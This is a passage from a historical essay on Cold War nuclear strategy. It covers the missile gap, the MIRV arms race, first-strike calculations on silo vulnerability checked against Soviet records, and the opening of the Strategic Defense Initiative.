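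Other evidence showed why the Soviets had so few missiles. On 24 October 1960 a new Soviet ICBM exploded at Tyuratam, killing many officials and test staff, including the commander of the Soviet missile forces, who Moscow said had died in an air crash. CIA analysts gradually worked out what had happened, and launches early in 1961 confirmed that the Soviets were testing successors to the SS-6. That spring Oleg Penkovskiy, a Soviet military intelligence colonel who was spying for the CIA and the British, told them that the missile gap was a hoax and that the Soviet ICBM programme was practically non-existent.

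Penkovskiy's word alone was not enough to settle the question, and the June 1961 estimate still gave 50 to 100 launchers. Satellite photographs taken that June and July resolved it. They showed ICBM bases that closely resembled the launch sites at the test range, so analysts now knew what to look for. By September they had good coverage of more than half the territory where ICBMs were most likely to be, and had found only five confirmed or possible complexes. A few more could be hidden in the rest, but dozens were very unlikely.

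The September estimate lowered the count of Soviet intercontinental missile launchers to between 10 and 25. Its forecast of 75 to 125 for mid-1963 proved right, while the Air Force's forecast of 250 was again much too high. The same evidence confirmed that the Soviets had about 250 to 300 launchers for medium-range missiles, which could reach Western Europe from most of their sites but could not reach the United States.

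### The election and the American build-up

Comparing an estimate with a later count shows how large the error was, but not whether leaders would have acted differently if they had known the true number. The evidence on that question is mixed.

The Soviets had four ICBM launchers in 1961, enough to threaten a few American cities. With 200, they might have contemplated a surprise attack on American bomber bases. Because the Soviet ICBMs were few and unprotected, the greater danger to first-strike stability was that the United States might attack first.

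John F. Kennedy made the gap an issue in the 1960 presidential campaign. In October he said on television that the Soviets were "going to be ahead of us in those very decisive weapons". Day shows that Kennedy knew about the intelligence, because Allen Dulles, the CIA director, had briefed him on Soviet missiles on 23 July. When Kennedy asked how the United States compared, Dulles referred him to the Pentagon. But Kennedy could not have learned from the briefing that the gap was imaginary, because a week later Dulles himself endorsed a forecast of 400 Soviet launchers by mid-1963. Kennedy exaggerated by relying on the Air Force's figures, though the CIA's were also alarming. The election was so close that nobody can say whether an accurate estimate would have changed the result.

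The size of the American build-up is hard to explain by the overestimate of Soviet missiles alone. The new administration began to retreat from the missile gap at a press briefing in February 1961, according to the Arms Control Association, yet it went on to enlarge the missile programme. By 1967 the United States had 1,054 ICBMs and 656 missiles on submarines. Robert McNamara, the defense secretary, said that year that the country would not have needed so large an arsenal if it had known more about Soviet plans. The corrected estimate of September 1961 had not removed the uncertainty about those plans. It still concluded that Soviet leaders wanted several hundred ICBM launchers as soon as practicable.

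Like the spending after Sputnik, the build-up improved first-strike stability, because many of the new missiles were in hardened silos or at sea. But the number of missiles also gave Moscow a strong reason to catch up.

### Khrushchev's bluff, Berlin and Cuba

Khrushchev encouraged the Americans' mistake by boasting that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". In February 1959 he announced that the Soviet Union had organised mass production of ICBMs, and CIA analysts accepted this as fact in a paper that June. When his son asked why he exaggerated, Khrushchev replied that the number of missiles mattered less than the Americans' belief in Soviet power.

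Khrushchev made the February announcement during a crisis over West Berlin, which the Western allies garrisoned deep inside East Germany. In November 1958 he had given them six months to accept a German peace treaty on his terms. NATO jointly refused, and the deadline passed. In a December 1960 paper reprinted in the CIA's *Soviet Strategic Force Development, 1960-72*, American estimators nevertheless concluded that the growth of Soviet missile power had "emboldened the Soviets to challenge the West on a vital issue like Berlin". Khrushchev knew he had hardly any ICBMs. If missiles did embolden him, it was because he expected the Americans to believe he had many, or because his medium-range missiles could devastate Western Europe.

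The Soviet bluff also helped American advocates of a larger missile force, and so helped create the inferiority it was meant to hide.

Washington exposed Khrushchev's deception in the autumn of 1961. The columnist Joseph Alsop published the main finding of the September estimate four days after its completion, and on 21 October the deputy defense secretary, Roswell Gilpatric, said publicly that American forces were far stronger than Soviet ones. Bird and Bird credit the estimate with undermining the deception just as a second Berlin crisis reached its peak. Gilpatric's speech is unlikely to have caused the Soviet retreat, because Khrushchev had already dropped his latest deadline on 17 October. Alsop's column came earlier and could have contributed. The Berlin Wall, which the East Germans had begun building in August, could also have contributed by stopping the flow of refugees that had made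 the city such an urgent problem.

Some historians argue that this exposure led to the Cuban missile crisis a year later. Once the bluff had failed, Khrushchev needed real missiles that could reach the United States. He had few ICBMs but many medium-range missiles, which could hit American cities from Cuba. A later estimate published by the State Department describes an interruption in Soviet ICBM deployment during the summer and autumn of 1962, mainly for technical reasons. The interruption came after he had decided to put missiles in Cuba, so it did not cause that decision, but it suggests how slowly he could have closed the gap from Soviet territory.

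The objection is that Khrushchev had other motives for sending missiles to Cuba and had known the true balance all along. In his memoirs he said his main purpose was to defend Cuba against an American invasion, and mentioned the balance of power as a further benefit. He also resented the American missiles in Turkey and had reason to fear an American first strike. Exposure ended his bluff but left his missile force unchanged. It may have made the Cuban plan more attractive, but the missile counts cannot show that he would have kept his missiles at home if the Americans had still believed him.

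### Whether overestimation is the rule

The missile gap became a standard example of how governments inflate threats. Wohlstetter challenged this lesson in the journal *Foreign Policy* in 1974. He compared the forecasts that defense secretaries gave Congress during the 1960s with the forces the Soviets later deployed, and found that the forecasts were usually too low. He used this finding to dispute the idea that exaggerated American fears had driven an arms race.

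The CIA's records support him on the numbers. In March 1963 the estimators saw no evidence that Moscow was trying to match the United States in intercontinental weapons, according to the State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–4–63*. A massive Soviet build-up followed. According to the CIA history, forecasts in the 1960s underestimated the number of Soviet ICBM launchers by about as many as earlier forecasts had overestimated it. The later error was a much smaller share of the Soviet force because the force had grown so large.

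A 1989 CIA review, reprinted by Garthoff, found that arms control limits made forecasts of the number of Soviet missiles and bombers accurate during the 1970s. But every estimate from 1974 to 1986 substantially exaggerated how fast the Soviets would modernise their forces. In 1975 analysts expected them to replace over 90% of their missiles and bombers within ten years, but the Soviets replaced less than 60%. Of 17 weapons whose arrival analysts had forecast since 1970, ten came later than predicted, six on time and one early.

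The direction of the error seems to have depended on the previous surprise. After finding so few ICBMs in 1961, the estimators underestimated later deployments. They then used the pace of the rapid build-up of the late 1960s as a guide and overestimated the deployments that followed, a mistake the 1989 reviewers noted.

Estimates can also change what they predict. Garthoff, a former CIA analyst, complains in the CIA's *Watching the Bear* that his colleagues rarely considered how American policies might affect Soviet forces. If the Soviet build-up of the 1960s was partly a response to the American one, the exaggerated forecasts of the 1950s helped to produce the missiles that later forecasts failed to predict. Wohlstetter's comparison cannot rule this out, because it measures the size of the forecasting errors and provides little evidence about why the Soviets built what they did.

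The 1989 reviewers recommended checking each new forecast against all those of the previous ten years, because small annual corrections could hide a long-running mistake. Twenty years earlier, Stoertz had described how estimators deliberately made such gradual adjustments between 1957 and 1960, when the Soviet missile force barely existed.

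## Multiple warheads: first-strike calculations checked against Soviet data

Satellite photographs settled the question of the missile gap because analysts could count launchers in them. During the 1970s both superpowers put several independently aimed warheads on single missiles, and the danger then depended largely on the warheads' accuracy, which satellites could not photograph. American analysts had to estimate that accuracy, and their estimates supported a fear that the Soviet Union could destroy almost all American land-based missiles in one attack. Soviet documents have since become available, so historians can repeat the calculations with Soviet figures.

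### How the missiles work and why the United States built them

An ordinary ballistic missile burns its engines for a few minutes and then releases a warhead, which coasts through space and falls on its target. A missile with MIRVs releases a small powered platform called the bus. The bus releases one warhead on a path to its target, changes speed and direction slightly, releases the next towards another target, and so on. The targets can be far apart, but must all lie within the footprint, the area the bus has enough fuel to cover. Some earlier missiles carried several warheads, but could only scatter them around a single target.

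According to the National Security Archive's *Multiple Independently Targetable Reentry Vehicles (MIRVs)*, the direct predecessors of the bus were two American space vehicles that could place several satellites in different orbits. Weapons designers had to make hydrogen bombs small enough to fit several on one missile. In 1966 the Air Force decided to enlarge the third stage of Minuteman, its main ICBM, so that the missile could lift them. Each warhead on the resulting Minuteman III had a yield of about 170 kilotons, compared with 1.2 megatons for the single warhead on Minuteman I.

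*MIRV* (Ruchonnet, 1976), a formerly secret history from the Livermore weapons laboratory, gives two main reasons for the multiple-warhead programme. The Soviet Union was building missile defences, which could be overwhelmed by many warheads arriving together, and the American list of targets kept growing. Cost was a third consideration. The United States had limited the number of its missiles, and adding warheads to existing missiles was cheaper than building new missiles and silos.

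Ruchonnet also lists the "enhancement of a first-strike capability" among the advantages, along with a better chance of keeping a second-strike capability. Both claims are reasonable, because when each missile carries more warheads, more warheads survive with any missile that escapes an attack, and a country that fires first can destroy more of the enemy's silos. The one inherent disadvantage he saw was that if a country has fewer, more heavily loaded missiles, the enemy needs to hit fewer targets.

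### The arithmetic of a first strike

In Schelling's example of missile cuts, an attacker would need more than 2,400 single-warhead missiles to reduce a force of 800 to fewer than 100, or a little over 240 if each missile carried ten warheads.

Suppose an attacker aims two warheads at each silo. If its missiles carry one warhead each, it uses two missiles to destroy at most one. A ten-warhead missile can threaten five silos. If those silos also hold ten-warhead missiles, the attacker uses ten warheads for a chance to destroy fifty. Both sides then have a reason to fire first, because each side's missiles are most valuable before the other side attacks.

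In the late 1970s American writers often assumed that the Soviet Union could soon destroy about 90% of American ICBMs with only 210 of its own 1,400. If each missile carried ten warheads, 210 missiles would provide 2,100 warheads, or about two for each of the 1,054 American silos. With one warhead per missile, the same attack would have required 2,100 ICBMs, more than the Soviet Union had.

Whether two warheads would actually destroy a silo depends on two distances. The lethal radius (LR) is the greatest distance at which the explosion still destroys the silo. The circular error probable (CEP) is the radius around the aim point within which half the warheads fall. The standard formula for the chance that one warhead destroys the silo is:

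1 − 0.5^((LR/CEP)²)

A warhead has a 50% chance of destroying a silo when its lethal radius equals its CEP, and a 94% chance when its lethal radius is twice its CEP. If two warheads succeed or fail independently, the silo's chance of surviving both is the square of its chance of surviving one.

*Assessing the Lethality of Conventional Weapons against Strategic Missile Silos* (Snyder, 2024) gives the formula and a method for finding the lethal radius from the blast's peak pressure in pounds per square inch (psi). For an explosion at ground level, this pressure is roughly 3,300*Y*/*r*³ + 192√(*Y*/*r*³), where *Y* is the yield in megatons and *r* is the distance in thousands of feet. A 0.5-megaton warhead produces 2,000 psi at about 960 feet, so its lethal radius against a silo that can withstand 2,000 psi is 0.293 km.

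Suppose the Soviet Union aimed two such warheads at each of 1,000 American silos. American intelligence estimated the CEP of the improved Soviet missiles of the late 1970s at 0.22 to 0.28 km. According to Podvig's *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008), Soviet records put the CEP of the largest of these missiles at 0.37 km.

| | CEP 0.25 km (American assumption) | CEP 0.37 km (Soviet records) |
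|---|---|---|
| Chance that one warhead destroys a silo | 61% | 35% |
| Chance that a silo survives two warheads | 15% | 42% |
| Silos left out of 1,000, if every warhead works | about 150 | about 420 |
| Silos left out of 1,000, if 85% of warheads work | about 230 | about 490 |

A difference of 120 metres in the estimated CEP therefore almost triples the number of surviving silos when every warhead works. The result is less sensitive to the lethal radius. Rougher methods give a radius of about 0.31 km, which would leave about 120 silos in the first case and 380 in the second.

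Accuracy matters more than explosive power because the lethal radius grows only with the cube root of the yield. Halving the CEP helps the attacker as much as making the warhead eight times as powerful. The small warheads on a MIRVed missile could therefore threaten silos once guidance improved.

The Congressional Budget Office's *Counterforce Issues for the U.S. Strategic Nuclear Forces* (1978) similarly estimated that Soviet missiles with an accuracy of 1,200 to 1,500 feet (0.37 to 0.46 km) could destroy about 40 to 60% of American ICBMs, while missiles accurate to 600 feet could destroy over 90%. It attributed the poorer accuracy to missiles that the Soviets were already deploying, but Soviet records show that that accuracy was about right for the next generation.

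### What the sum leaves out

The first row of survivors in the table assumes every warhead works. US Strategic Command, whose testing rules appear in the Nautilus Institute's *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01*, defines reliability as the probability that a warhead will detonate at its designated point, excluding enemy action. The table's last row uses 85% reliability, the figure in Podvig's calculations, and assumes the two warheads aimed at a silo come from different missiles. If they came from the same missile, a failed launch would stop both.

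An attacker cannot simply aim more warheads at each silo, because the first explosions over a missile field can destroy or deflect the warheads that follow, an effect called fratricide. The Congressional Budget Office thought this would limit an attacker to one or two explosions per silo, so most of the 6,000 to 7,000 warheads it expected on Soviet ICBMs would be useless in such an attack.

The formula also assumes that a silo fails at one exact pressure, when the outcome actually depends on how long the pressure lasts and on the surrounding soil. Snyder reports that some analysts find the simple method slightly too favourable to the attacker and others find it about right, while Podvig says simple models tend, if anything, to underestimate the attack. The disagreement is small compared with the effect of the CEP.

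Soviet planners could not have counted on the average result, because they would have had only one attempt, using thousands of warheads that had never been launched together. The Congressional Budget Office calculated that an attack expected to leave 100 American missiles intact had a 5% chance of leaving 250.

Above all, the calculation leaves out the rest of the American force. In 1978 long-range bombers carried about half of the force's destructive power, measured by the area it could destroy, and submarines carried about half of its warheads. An attacker would also struggle to destroy the bombers and the silos together because, as the political scientist Charles Glaser points out, the best attack on either would give the other enough warning to launch.

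### Why the superpowers did not ban MIRVs

A ban would have prevented this problem, but it was practical only for a short time. Satellites and radar could detect flight tests, but once a country had finished testing, outsiders could not tell how many warheads its deployed missiles carried. The United States began testing MIRVs in August 1968. By June 1969 it had flown seven tests of MIRVed ICBMs and scheduled 21 more for the following year.

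*Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels* (Kieninger, 2016) reconstructs what happened next, mainly from American archives. Gerard Smith directed the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency and led the American delegation to the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT). In 1969 he proposed that both sides stop where they were, with no new ICBM launchers, no MIRVs and no missile defences. His agency predicted that by 1978 the Soviet Union could put eight warheads on each of its large SS-9 missiles. Four hundred such missiles could then carry 3,200 accurate warheads to the Minuteman silos.

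President Nixon did not let Smith present the proposal to the Soviets. He and Henry Kissinger, his national security adviser, saw MIRVs as an American advantage and did not want to give it up. The Soviet Union was deploying 200 to 300 new missiles a year, and Congress was unlikely to pay for a matching American build-up.

In April 1970 the United States proposed a ban on multiple warheads to satisfy Congress, but Kissinger attached terms that he expected Moscow to reject. The proposal covered testing and deployment but not production, and it required inspections on Soviet territory. The Soviets replied with a proposal to ban production and deployment but not testing, with no inspections. Each proposal suited the side that made it, because the Americans had almost finished their tests and the Soviets had not begun theirs.

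Inspections were probably unnecessary for a ban on testing, since Kissinger's own science advisers and a presidential advisory committee under John McCloy thought that American intelligence could monitor one without them. Michael Krepon writes in *MIRVs and Remorse, Sort Of* (Arms Control Wonk, 2009) that the American conditions also included inspections of Soviet anti-aircraft missiles and the dismantling of early warning radars. He quotes the memoirs of the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, who recalled Kissinger joking that the Soviets were clever to suggest banning something that only the Americans had.

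Historians still disagree about why the White House was so determined. *Roundtable XXIII-11* (Talmadge, Cunningham and colleagues, 2021) discusses the question with the political scientist Brendan Green, whose book *The Revolution that Failed* covers American nuclear policy from 1969 to 1979. Green argues that a ban would have required the United States to suspend its tests first, and that officials feared Congress would never let them resume, even if the Soviets cheated. Moscow could then have drawn out the talks while it caught up. Glaser puts more weight on the armed forces, whose support Nixon needed to get any treaty through the Senate. Smith himself blamed a "common military interest in letting MIRV run free" in both capitals.

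These explanations can all be partly right. The American records show clearly that the White House designed its offer to fail, but not whether Moscow would have accepted a better one. Soviet negotiators did not raise MIRVs in the exploratory talks of late 1969, although Smith thought they might have been waiting for the Americans to do so. William Hyland, who worked for Kissinger, later called the refusal to ban MIRVs the key decision of the talks, but he doubted that Nixon could have both imposed a ban on the Pentagon and persuaded the Soviets to agree.

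The first SALT agreements, in May 1972, limited missile launchers and missile defences but not the number of warheads on each missile. The limit on defences removed one of the two original reasons for MIRVs, but both sides kept deploying them. Krepon argues in Arms Control Wonk's *Retrospectives on MIRVing in the First Nuclear Age* (2016) that the desire to attack more military targets and the growth of the Soviet force were enough to keep the programme going.

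### How fast the Soviet Union caught up

The first Minuteman III missiles entered service in June 1970, and MIRVed missiles on submarines followed in 1971. In June 1972 Kissinger told senators that the United States would keep its lead in warheads throughout the five-year agreement on offensive missiles, even if the Soviets deployed MIRVs. The Soviets began flight tests in the summer of 1973 and deployed their first MIRVed ICBMs in 1974, four years after the United States but about four years earlier than Smith's agency had forecast in 1969.

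The Soviet Union had larger missiles. Its three new types, which the Americans called the SS-17, SS-19 and SS-18, carried four, six and eight warheads respectively, and a later SS-18 carried ten. According to Podvig's figures, by 1978–79 the Soviet Union had almost 500 of these missiles with more than 3,000 warheads, while the American ICBM force had about 2,200 warheads. The Soviet Union was slower at sea, where it deployed no MIRVed missiles until 1979.

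In July 1970 Kissinger sent Nixon a memo on how vulnerable American silos would become once the Soviets had MIRVs. In March 1973 he warned a colleague that matching the Soviet MIRVs would not help, because it "just makes it a first strike world again". Two months later he asked Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, to accept a ban on testing MIRVs on Soviet land-based missiles, while the United States kept the MIRVs it had already deployed. Brezhnev refused. In private, Kissinger called the American position on MIRVs so cynical that it embarrassed him. In November 1974 Brezhnev and President Ford agreed on a ceiling of 1,320 MIRVed launchers each, which was far too high to protect either side's silos.

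In December 1974 Kissinger told reporters that he regretted not having considered the consequences of MIRVs more carefully in 1969 and 1970, and in 1979 he told senators that both countries would have been better off without them. Krepon considers these regrets disingenuous because Kissinger and the other main participants knew what would follow. The 1970 memo supports Krepon's view. The Soviet MIRVs surprised Washington mainly because they arrived so soon, before the Americans had used their lead to bargain for anything.

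### The window of vulnerability

By the late 1970s, many Americans expected a dangerous period to begin in the early 1980s. They thought the Soviet Union would soon have missiles accurate enough to destroy American silos, while the American missiles meant to restore the balance would not be ready until the middle or end of the decade. Commentators called this interval the "window of vulnerability".

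Those who warned of a Soviet first strike argued that an attack on the American silos would destroy the only American weapons able to hit Soviet silos quickly. They did not usually claim that the Soviets could escape retaliation altogether. The president could still destroy Soviet cities with submarines and bombers, but he might do nothing, because the Soviets would have enough missiles left to destroy American cities in return. In this view, Soviet leaders who knew this could take more risks elsewhere without ever firing a missile.

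A serious weakness of the argument is that it requires Soviet leaders to stake their country on an American president's restraint after a nuclear attack on American soil. American intelligence estimated in 1980 that the rest of the American force could destroy more than 70% of Soviet economic value. But deterrence also depends on what leaders and allies believe about such threats, so the theory could influence policy even if nobody intended to test it.

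When the Soviets began deploying MIRVed missiles in 1974, American intelligence agencies estimated their CEP at no better than about 470 metres and did not expect a serious threat to silos until the middle or late 1980s. In 1976 a panel of outside experts called Team B reviewed the same intelligence, disputed these estimates and concluded that Moscow was seeking the ability to fight and win a nuclear war. Later official estimates used a CEP of about 400 metres and were closer to the panel's view of Soviet aims.

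That revision was modest. The more important change came after October 1977, when the Soviets began testing improved versions of their missiles. American analysts seem to have taken these for the accurate generation they had not expected until the 1980s, and lowered the estimated CEP to match.

Podvig checked the estimates against the papers of Vitalii Kataev, an adviser to the Communist Party's secretary for the defence industry. The papers are now at Stanford University.

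| | American estimate | Soviet records |
|---|---|---|
| CEP of the first MIRVed ICBMs | 470 m, later about 400 m | 650–700 m |
| CEP of the improved versions | 220–280 m | 350–430 m |
| Hardness of Soviet silos | 5,000 psi or much more | 1,500 psi at most |
| Soviet ICBMs surviving an American first strike, late 1970s | about 650 | about 300, by Podvig's calculation |
| Soviet ICBM warheads in the 1980s | about 10,000 by 1988 | 6,200–6,500 planned |

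Team B and the agencies it criticised both overestimated the accuracy of Soviet missiles, though the agencies were closer. The Soviet Union eventually developed missiles with a CEP of about 220 metres, but it did not decide to build them until 1983 or deploy them until 1988. In 1985 American analysts revised their estimate of the SS-19's CEP from about 220 to 390 metres, and the new figure agrees with Soviet records.

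Podvig then repeated the American calculation with Soviet data on accuracy, yield and numbers. In 1981 American intelligence had estimated that Soviet missiles could destroy 75 to 80% of the Minuteman silos, using two warheads on each. He found that the Soviets barely reached that level in 1991. His model gave the American results when he used the American assumptions, so the disagreement comes from the data, not the method.

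He goes a little too far in concluding that the window "did not exist" and that the Soviet force could never have destroyed most of the Minuteman missiles. His own figures show that by 1983 the Soviet Union had 278 improved SS-18s with ten warheads each, enough to aim two warheads at every American silo. In the worked example, warheads with that missile's recorded accuracy and 85% reliability destroy about half of the silos. The records better support the conclusion that the threat was much smaller than estimated and took about ten years longer than predicted to reach the level Americans feared.

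The Soviet figures also have limits. Engineers recorded a maximum error, which Podvig had to convert into a CEP. They measured it in test flights of about 6,300 km, while a flight to the American silos would have been 8,000 to 9,000 km. The longer flight would probably have made the warheads less accurate, which would strengthen his case.

His evidence on Soviet intentions is less direct. Around 1970, Soviet officials argued over whether to keep missiles in weak silos, which suited only a first strike, or build a force that could retaliate. They chose multiple warheads in hardened silos, partly so that more of them would survive an attack. They tested missile electronics against radiation and designed guidance systems that could launch a missile within about three minutes of an attack on its silo. They also tested a guided warhead that would have been far more accurate, but shelved it in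 1980. These choices fit a plan for retaliation better than a plan to strike first. They do not entirely rule out an interest in fighting a nuclear war, since a country that hoped to fight one would also want its missiles to survive.

### American silos seen from Moscow

Soviet officers made similar inferences about American missiles. In the last years of the Soviet Union and just afterwards, BDM, a Pentagon contractor, interviewed former Soviet commanders, analysts and weapons designers. BDM completed its study in 1995, and Burr and Savranskaya (2009) published it in *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure*.

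Nearly all the interviewees said they had believed that the United States was preparing for a first strike. One reason was that in satellite photographs the American silos seemed to have little overhead protection and stood close to one another and to their launch control centres. Soviet commanders reasoned that missiles so easy to destroy must be first-strike weapons. Americans saw large Soviet missiles with many warheads and concluded that Moscow wanted to disarm them, although each side regarded its own weapons as a deterrent.

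The interviewees also described leaders who were frightened of nuclear war. A 1968 study by the Soviet defence ministry found that the country could not win one even if it struck first. A general recalled that Brezhnev trembled at a 1972 command exercise when officers asked him to press a button, and that he asked his defence minister whether it was definitely an exercise.

Threatening the Soviet Union was still dangerous. The BDM researchers concluded that American analysts had overestimated Soviet aggressiveness but had come to play down the chance that Moscow would strike first if it believed an American attack was coming. In a crisis, American officials might therefore have put their forces on higher alert without realising how dangerous this would look to Soviet leaders.

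Former officials have reasons to describe their own plans as defensive, and memories fade. Andrew Marshall, BDM's sponsor at the Pentagon, also doubted the officials' claim that the defence industry, rather than the high command, had driven the growth in missile numbers. But their claim that they wanted a force able to retaliate agrees with Kataev's papers, which officials wrote at the time for other purposes.

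### Harder silos, faster launch and new missiles

The Soviet Union hardened its silos, but less than Americans believed. By 1985 fewer than a third of them could withstand 1,500 psi, and about 40% could withstand no more than 150 psi. Hardening brings diminishing returns. By Snyder's formula, doubling a silo's strength from 2,000 to 4,000 psi reduces the lethal radius of a half-megaton warhead by only about a fifth, from 0.29 to 0.23 km. An attacker can cancel the improvement by making its missiles a fifth more accurate.

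Launch on warning was cheaper, and it made the accuracy of the attack irrelevant. In the 1960s, according to a Soviet witness, Premier Alexei Kosygin forbade officials even to discuss it. Defence leaders later emphasised it more, and during the 1970s the Soviet Union completed a network of warning radars and began launching warning satellites. Podvig thinks geography still left too little time to fire before the first warheads landed. The more realistic option was to launch while warheads were already exploding at neighbouring silos.

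In 1982, Glaser and Albert Carnesale recommended that the United States develop the means to launch under attack, as one of several precautions. MIRVs thus gave both the United States and the Soviet Union a stronger reason to rely on quick decisions. The false alarm at NORAD in November 1979 came as Americans were growing more worried about their missile silos.

Making the missiles mobile was a safer solution. The Soviet Union deployed a truck-mounted ICBM in 1985 and trains carrying ten-warhead missiles soon afterwards. An enemy cannot aim at a missile whose position it doesn't know, so these weapons improved Soviet second-strike capability without giving leaders less time to decide.

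The United States planned a new ICBM, the MX, that would be mobile and have greater striking power. The Congressional Budget Office described proposals to move it at random through trenches 10 to 12 miles long, or among several shelters. The MX would have added about $25 billion to the cost of American strategic forces between 1979 and 2000. The main alternative, Trident II, was an accurate submarine missile able to destroy hardened silos, and would have added almost $29 billion.

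Supporters argued that these weapons would deter an attack on the silos, because the United States could answer by destroying the missiles the Soviets had held back. But these weapons could also destroy silos in a first strike, and the Soviets could not be sure which use the Americans intended. The Soviet Union had more to fear from this because it relied more on ICBMs. *Negotiating Primacy*, a study of arms control in the 1980s, gives American estimates that in 1980 ICBMs carried 75% of Soviet strategic warheads and 24% of American ones.

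The budget analysts also considered a slower option, in which bombers would launch accurate cruise missiles at the remaining Soviet silos. The bombers would take several hours to reach the Soviet Union, so Moscow would have less reason to see them as first-strike weapons. This was the cheapest way to attack silos, at about $14 billion.

They specifically warned against putting the MX in ordinary silos. There it could destroy over 90% of Soviet ICBMs if it fired first but would be vulnerable to attack, so the Soviets would have a strong incentive to strike it early in a crisis. In 1983 a presidential commission chaired by Brent Scowcroft recommended this basing. The commission also rejected the idea that the Soviets could carry out a disarming attack, which ended most of the public argument about the window of vulnerability. By then, fear of such an attack had helped justify the MX, Trident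 II and, according to Podvig, SDI.

MIRVs therefore weakened both kinds of stability. They increased the reward for attacking silos first, and the exaggerated estimates encouraged the United States to build weapons that made Soviet silos more vulnerable in turn. The danger was limited because enough submarines, bombers and later mobile missiles could survive any first strike to inflict extreme damage in retaliation.

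### Whether the competition brought a real advantage

Most accounts of MIRVs treat the competition to build them as a mistake. In this view, once each side could absorb an attack and still destroy the other, extra counterforce weapons were useless and dangerous. Theorists attributed the American pursuit of them to the influence of the armed forces and the arms industry.

Green rejects this view. He argues that the ability to retaliate was never permanently secure, because new technology could undermine it, and that a country could benefit from making its rival doubt its own ability to retaliate. Even if the country could never disarm its rival, the pressure might make the rival more cautious, force it to spend money on protecting its weapons, and reassure the country's allies. Because the United States was better at advanced technology and the Soviet Union was better at building in large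 numbers, it made sense for American leaders to limit the number of launchers by treaty but not accuracy or MIRVs.

He supports the argument with evidence of Soviet weakness and thousands of pages of declassified records. A senior former intelligence official told him that in the 1970s the United States "could have taken out" every Soviet missile submarine at sea on a signal. In a November 1976 assessment, the State Department predicted that, with the MX deployed, an American first strike in the mid-1980s could destroy nearly 90% of Soviet strategic warheads, which it called a reasonably close approximation of a disarming strike.

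Glaser, who helped develop the view that Green attacks, concedes that Soviet leaders had grounds to worry about their future ability to retaliate, but he denies that the United States gained much from this. He argues that even a small part of the Soviet arsenal could have caused damage far greater than anything at stake in a dispute, so American threats would have been little more credible than before. He also finds that officials in the documents rarely connect the new weapons to any estimate of the damage they would prevent. Fiona Cunningham, another reviewer in the Talmadge and colleagues discussion, notes that the records contain no explanation of how leaders expected an incomplete advantage to help them in a crisis.

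Green replies that busy leaders seldom write out such reasoning, that the most sensitive calculations remain secret, and that Congress would have stopped any programme openly designed to remove the Soviet deterrent. He adds that his case does not depend on crises, because leaders valued the peacetime benefits. *Negotiating Primacy* provides some support for this. It reports that Harold Brown, President Carter's defense secretary, defended the MX partly by arguing that it would make the Soviets spend money on protecting their silos instead of on more threatening weapons.

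Green's account of Nixon's motive is convincing. The records show how highly Nixon valued the American lead, which makes his refusal to give up MIRVs look much less like an oversight. The benefits of keeping them are harder to establish. The Soviet Union did spend heavily on radiation-resistant electronics and mobile missiles, but Podvig attributes most of its build-up to the momentum of its own defence industry, so American pressure may explain only part of the cost.

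Green also thinks theorists have overstated the dangers of arms racing, but the BDM interviews are evidence against this. American weapons that may have strained the Soviet budget also helped persuade Soviet commanders that an American first strike was coming, and for years they kept a plan to pre-empt it.

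## The Strategic Defense Initiative: engineering studies and Soviet documents

On 23 March 1983 President Reagan called on American scientists to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete" by finding a way to shoot down missiles in flight. No weapon that could do this existed, but the speech alarmed Moscow. Soviet leaders spent much of the next four years trying to restrict the research, although their own scientists doubted that it would produce a working weapon before the end of the century. Vitalii Kataev's papers, the source of the Soviet figures on missile accuracy, also record how Moscow responded.

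### What Reagan proposed

Reagan's speech contained no design for a missile defense. That summer a team of specialists, the Fletcher study, drew up a five-year, $25 billion research plan. Gerold Yonas led its panel on beam weapons and became SDI's first chief scientist. In *It's Laboratory or Goodbye*, he recalls that every beam weapon the panel considered still needed many advances in science and technology.

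The planners wanted several layers of defence, each attacking missiles at a different stage of flight. The most valuable layer would work in the boost phase, the first three to five minutes, while the engines are still burning. The hot exhaust makes a missile easy to see, and one hit can stop all its warheads. Once the missile has released ten warheads and many decoys, the defender has far more targets and no hot exhaust to guide the interceptors. But a missile in its boost phase is still close to its launch site, deep in enemy territory, so most of the proposed boost-phase weapons would have to be in orbit.

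The candidates included orbiting chemical lasers, particle beams, and an X-ray laser powered by a nuclear explosion. The physicist Edward Teller promoted the X-ray laser, but Reagan's science adviser later called the claims made for it "unadulterated lies". By the end of the decade the programme had turned from beams to Brilliant Pebbles, thousands of small orbiting interceptors that would ram missiles as they climbed.

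### Why a leaky defence could threaten retaliation

A defence could worry Moscow even if it could not protect American cities from a full attack. If the United States struck first, the defence would only have to stop the Soviet missiles that survived.

Suppose the Soviet Union has 2,000 missile warheads and the United States has enough interceptors to shoot down 150 of them.

| Who strikes first | Soviet warheads launched | Shot down | Warheads that arrive |
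|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | 2,000 | 150 (7.5%) | 1,850 |
| United States, destroying half the Soviet force | 1,000 | 150 (15%) | 850 |
| United States, destroying 90% of the Soviet force | 200 | 150 (75%) | 50 |

The defence barely affects a full Soviet attack, but it stops three-quarters of the retaliation after a very successful American first strike. Such a strike cuts the number of warheads reaching the United States from 2,000 to 200 without the defence, a factor of 10, and from 1,850 to 50 with it, a factor of 37. Both governments then have more reason to fire first in a crisis, the Americans to limit the damage and the Soviets to avoid losing most of their force.

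The effect depends on the defence having limited capacity. A system that stopped half of any attack, whatever its size, would let through 1,000 warheads in the first case and 100 in the last, and the benefit of striking first would still be tenfold. Real defences, however, have a limited number of interceptors. Retaliation after a first strike would also be poorly coordinated, with damaged communications and missiles launched at different times.

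American intelligence analysts applied the same reasoning to Soviet defences. In an estimate from the time of Reagan's speech, quoted in Podvig's *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?*, they judged that the Soviets would have little confidence in these defences against a full American attack but would see considerable value in them against a weakened American retaliation.

Fifty warheads could still destroy dozens of cities, and no president could have counted on a first strike that destroyed 90% of the Soviet force. The second row of the table is a better guide to what an attacker might achieve, and the defence makes little difference in that case. A leaky defence is therefore dangerous mainly when combined with very effective counterforce weapons. In 1983 the Soviets could see that the United States was developing the MX and Trident II, and was about to deploy new missiles in Europe that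 could strike Soviet territory with very little warning.

### What the engineers concluded

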